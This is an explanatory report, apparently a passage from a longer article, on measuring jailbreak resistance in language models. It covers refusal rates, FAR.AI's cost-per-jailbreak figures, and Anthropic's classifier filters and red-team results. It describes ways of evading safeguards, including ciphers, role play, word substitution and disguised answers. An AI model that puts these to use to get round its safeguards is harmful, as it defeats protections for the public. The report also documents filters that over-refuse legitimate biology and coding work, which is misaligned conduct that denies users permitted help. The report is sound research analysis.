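OpenAI instead reports refusal rates. On its own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

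Some of that drop may come from how OpenAI chose the attacks. For one group of tests in Astra's system card, attacking models wrote prompts designed to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to do badly on them. If OpenAI built its cyber set the same way, Sol's 59% reflects attacks selected partly because they worked on models like Sol, which gave Astra an advantage as the newer model.

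OpenAI kept one attacking model's output out of Astra's training and used that model for half of the prompts in the system card's tests. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over a conversation and were quite different from the ones used in training. These results are better evidence of a general improvement, but a refusal rate still doesn't measure how long a person would need to get past the refusals, since an expert whose attacks fail nine times in ten may find one that works in an afternoon.

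### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI measure robustness in money instead of hours. They tested random and expert-chosen combinations of jailbreak techniques on models accessed through the companies' ordinary developer interfaces. These tests are the basis of the AI Security Leaderboard, which FAR.AI launched in July 2026.

To keep costs down, Timm and colleagues tested the combinations in three stages across five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests per subject and dropped it for that subject if it failed on more than half. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, with the same cutoff. In the last stage, a combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of a subject's 72 requests (75%).

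This standard is looser than the UK institute's in one respect. FAR.AI's judges checked that an answer was detailed and relevant, but not that it was correct.

The 1,000 random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing the search cost by the number found gives $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses these figures for its headline claim that two of the four models "broke for under $300".

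In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that works in at least one subject, and the report has none for biology. The announcement overstates this one result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every subject.

An average over dozens of jailbreaks is also not quite what an attacker wants to know, since one may be enough. Timm and colleagues therefore estimated a second price, for somebody who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable. This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and continues to 103 only if it works on at least half of them. The expected cost is

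c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × R

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a combination passes the first check, and W is the number of the n tested combinations expected to pass both checks. R raises the price when the successful combinations are near-copies of each other, because an attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find. If a tenth of the combinations pass the first check, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103.

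| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | None found | None found |

By this measure, jailbreaking Gemini costs more than $300 in every subject. An attacker who skips the quick first check would pay roughly five to eleven times as much for either model.

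The two measures can also differ on which subject a model is weakest in. Cyber was Grok's cheapest subject on the simple average, at $24 per jailbreak, but on the second measure it is the most expensive of the four subjects with a price in the table. Grok's cyber jailbreaks may have been mostly variations on a few ideas, which would raise their cost on the second measure. The order of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts, because Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions widely and Grok was always cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini.

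These prices include only the model companies' usage fees. The calculation assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software for combining and testing techniques, which somebody starting from nothing would first have to build. However, FAR.AI says that a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes with a simple web search.

Newer models were not always safer here either. The random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for the older Grok 4.3. In biology, though, the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

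### What "none found" can tell us

FAR.AI puts the price of a jailbreak at more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure is a statistical lower limit calculated from the number of combinations that failed, not an amount anyone paid.

Suppose a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance of testing 1,000 at random and finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p were 0.3%, that chance would be about 5%. So after 1,000 failures, we can be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 0.3%. An attacker would then need at least 333 tests on average to find one, and the cost of those tests sets the lower limit on the price. There is no upper limit, because p could be zero.

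Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for every case without a universal jailbreak, including Grok and Gemini in biology. The figure therefore can't show whether Fable 5 is stronger than Sol, or whether either is stronger than Grok on biological requests. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the $14,200 limit would have roughly doubled with the same models.

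The figure is also a limit on the average cost, so FAR.AI's claim that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much is too strong. If p were 0.3%, someone who tested just 100 combinations, for around $4,300, would have about a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

Some successful jailbreaks may have gone uncounted. In a check against human labels, FAR.AI's automatic judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed. The judges must miss fewer successes from strong attacks, since ten combinations did reach 75% in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, these error rates are a reason to be careful with the two "none found" entries in the table.

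The most important limitation is that FAR.AI fixed every prompt in advance, including any follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because of their cost. They note that these attacks can work especially well on the strongest models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest test possible.

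A human expert adapts all the time, and the institute's results show how much difference that can make. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in April. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.5, at the end of June, and found none in any subject. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in between, which could explain the different results. But the two groups' results also differed for GPT-5.6. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, and FAR.AI found none the week after.

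The seven experts in the 2026 prompt injection study cost about $20,000 for 144 hours, or $139 an hour. At that rate, the institute's six hours would cost a little over $800, far below $14,200. This estimate is rough because the institute's experts may well cost more, and it leaves out the years they spent developing their skill. But for somebody who can hire such people, random search is probably not the cheapest way to break a strong model.

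According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored it on 1 July, after the problem had been dealt with and before FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July. The newsletter doesn't say whether the jailbreak was universal or how long it took to find.

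## How much of the improvement comes from refusal training, and how much from filters around the model?

The UK institute's testers attack the whole product, so the longer time they now need to get past its safeguards could come from better refusals, better filters or both. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which has tested the same model with and without filters. On chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the filters seem to provide most of the protection against determined attackers. The filters cover few other subjects, so elsewhere better protection has to come mostly from the model.

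### How a filter decides what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. The process starts with a written list of what users may and may not get, which the company calls a constitution. In its announcement, Anthropic gives the example of a list that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model without refusal training then writes both allowed and prohibited requests, and answers to them. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless requests to reduce false alarms.

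These examples train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful:

p(harmful | y₁ … yₜ)

Here y₁ to yₜ are the tokens written so far. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold at any point, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

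Users see the answer as the model writes it, so the filter has to act early. In one of Anthropic's tests, an apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that showed users up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

### Why persuading the model may not be enough

The library chatbot must not reveal the ending of a detective novel, but when a reader says they are writing a quiz for the book club, the model tells them that the gardener did it. A filter that checks only the answer still blocks it for naming the murderer, because the story about the quiz is not part of the filter's input.

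The filter also has a simpler task than the model because, as a classifier, it doesn't have to be helpful or follow the user's instructions. Those goals can compete with refusal and make a chat model answer when it should refuse. The filter also checks the whole answer, so if an attack only gets the model past its usual opening refusal, the filter can still block the answer a few sentences later.

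The reader could respond by having the chatbot call the gardener "the lighthouse". A filter that reads only the answer might then not recognize that it is about the gardener. Attackers used substitutions like this against Anthropic's first filters.

### Testing the layers separately

Anthropic first put prototype filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten questions about weapons. About 183 of the 405 people it invited actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400). None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions in even half as much detail as an unprotected model.

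The two main strategies in the best reports were rewording harmful questions to look innocent and asking for very long answers, which were more likely to match the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues think many of the resulting answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

The researchers then ran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts with different layers of protection.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
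|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input filter stopped six in seven of the rest, and the output filter stopped three-quarters of what remained.

This comparison probably understates what refusal training can do. The red teamers wrote their prompts to get past a filtered system, often by changing what the question asked. Sharma and colleagues think this is why even the unprotected model gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time. Questions softened in this way also give a trained model less reason to refuse.

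The prototype was too strict for ordinary use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. An improved version, which covered chemical weapons, was much more practical. In an automated test, jailbreaks against a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 86% of the time without filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's own training.

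The test included many of the most effective known attacks, and the researchers had discarded prompts that failed on a model without refusal training, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how often people would succeed.

The improved filters raised the refusal rate in ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000. The increase was not statistically significant, but it was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

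### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model protected by filters answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one.

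The successful strategies included ciphers, role play and replacing revealing words with innocent ones, so enough people with enough time could still get past both the model and its filters by rewording. The 3,700 hours are the participants' combined total, about 11 hours per person, and don't show how long the winner took.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a criminal without expertise would struggle to judge. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those users found.

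### Reading both sides of the conversation

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in these filters. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them, or they could have the model disguise its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a second generation of filters meant to deal with both.

These disguises make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% and 49% with two of the attacks. A filter can therefore make a successful jailbreak less useful by forcing the attacker to use a heavier disguise. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

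The main change was to replace the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. In the library example, its input would include the agreement to call the gardener "the lighthouse". The exchange classifier needed more computation, so the researchers next added a filter that needs less, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier.

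In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Red teamers attacked each system using eight questions about weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grader's criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that got more than five harmful answers counted as high-risk.

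| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four attacks on the separate filters worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. High-risk attacks on the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours, and the only one on the final version took 30. These times are the red teamers' own reports and exclude unsuccessful work. Red teaming of the final version took an estimated 1,736 hours in total.

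The final version had the lowest rate of successful high-risk attacks per attempt, but the comparison is uncertain because there was only one success. If the final version were as easy to break as the separate filters, we would expect about 3.7 successful high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first row to Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last, so some of the improvement could have come from the models' own training. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that the system's robustness depended largely on the filters.

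No one in the bounty programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either the two-stage version or the final version. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the lack of one for the final version may partly reflect who tested it.

The savings in computing are much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its filters add about 1% to the computing needed to run Opus 4. It also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. Compared with the separate filters in the newer study, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is only about a third.

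The probe may be especially useful against role play. Earlier experiments found that role play can weaken a model's internal signal for refusal while leaving its signal for harmfulness intact. A probe that detects the harmfulness signal could block the answer when the model fails to refuse. It would then be hard to separate the filter's contribution from the model's, because the probe depends on what the model has learned to recognise.

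### The same model with two sets of filters

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offer another way to separate the effects of refusal training and filters. They are the same model, but the public gets Fable with strong filters, while a small group of trusted organisations gets Mythos with fewer. When a filter blocks a hacking request to Fable 5, the system sends it to a weaker model, originally Opus 4.8.

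According to Anthropic, Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, while Mythos 5 does far better. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so the difference must come from the filters. But these tests don't measure how well the filters withstand someone trying to get around them.

SC Media reports a test in which Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when blocked. The result suggests that Fable 5 was much better protected, but the models differ in both training and filters, so the test can't show which made the difference.

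A product can also gain stronger filters without its model becoming better at refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave the hacking filters a wider safety margin, so they block more requests that are probably harmless.

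Safety instructions in the system prompt on Claude's website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. These instructions are separate from both refusal training and filters, so they make it even harder to explain why one product is safer than another.

Filters are also easier to repair. In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had jailbroken it, getting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a minor bypass, since weaker models could do the same things. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

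### Scale AI's test of hacking requests

In September 2026, Scale AI sent six models 1,849 single-message prompts about hacking, written by people using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of prompts, or roughly 800 harmful answers. The rate was under 16% for every closed model from a leading developer, and under 1% for the best two, or fewer than 20 harmful answers each.

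Filters could explain this gap, because anyone can run an open-weight model without them, but the models also had different developers and different refusal training. The score counts both a refusal by the model and a block by a filter as no violation, so it can't distinguish between them. A less capable model might also score well just because its answers are too vague to use.

To separate these causes, Scale AI would need to send the same prompts to the closed models with their filters off, and to the open-weight model with a filter added. The test also provides little evidence about what happens when a person keeps trying, because each prompt was a single message.

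### Has refusal training improved as well?

There is good evidence that the models themselves have improved, though progress has been uneven. In text tests, OpenAI's o1 was safer than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. GPT-6 Astra resisted adaptive attackers better than earlier models even without its production classifiers, though GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such gain over GPT-5.5 Thinking.

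The UK AI Security Institute credits both refusal training and filters for the longer time it takes to jailbreak models on biological misuse, naming OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as examples.

Trained refusals matter most on subjects that the filters don't cover, because there someone who rewords a request only has to get past the model. For instance, Anthropic lists fraud and scams among the subjects outside the scope of Fable 5's hacking filters, though separate classifiers cover some of the subjects on that list.

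### What filters get wrong

A filter can block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026, it rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced these blocks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

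Most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes even if it blocks very little traffic. A filter that blocks 0.05% of traffic blocks 500 exchanges in every million. If only 10 of the million were real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the filter caught them all, the other 490 blocks would be false alarms. That many false alarms might be acceptable when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, but they are harder to justify for less serious harms.

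Hacking is a particularly difficult case because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Oathout and colleagues argue that refusing to explain how a port scanner finds open connections on a network protects nobody, since an attacker can ask a more permissive model. This argument is weaker when the blocked model can do something that no freely available model can.

Filters, like refusal training, have trouble with requests that a professional and a criminal might word identically. One solution is to check who is asking. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology filters, and merely claiming to be a researcher isn't enough to get that access.

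People may also not know that a filter has affected their answer. Fable 5 originally had hidden safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. After criticism from researchers, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and apologised for getting the balance wrong. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

A filter works only while the developer controls the system, so it can't protect an open-weight model that people run themselves. The UK AI Security Institute mentions early evidence for removing some harmful material from the training data so that the model never learns it. It is still unclear how well this works in practice.

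### Dividing the credit

Even with perfect measurements, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between refusal training and filters, because they stop some of the same attacks. Suppose 100 attacks succeed against a model with no protection, 40 with refusal training alone, 10 with filters alone and 5 with both. Refusal training then stops 60 attacks when added to the unprotected model, but only 5 when added to a model that already has filters.

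| Order of adding protection | Attacks stopped by training | Attacks stopped by filters |
|---|---|---|
| Training first | 60 | 35 |
| Filters first | 5 | 90 |

Both rows describe the same system. Whichever layer comes second is credited with less of the improvement, because the first has already stopped many of the attacks the second would have caught.

Filters accounted for 13.5 of the 15.5 percentage points by which the attack success rate fell, even though Sharma and colleagues added them second, which normally gives them the smaller share. This is strong evidence that filters caused most of the improvement against the prompts tested. But people wrote those prompts to beat a filtered system, and they might have used quite different wording against a model that relied on refusal training alone.

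The institute's increase from ten minutes to seven hours can't be divided between refusal training and filters. Doing so would require timing experts against each model with its filters on and off, and letting them adapt their attacks each time.
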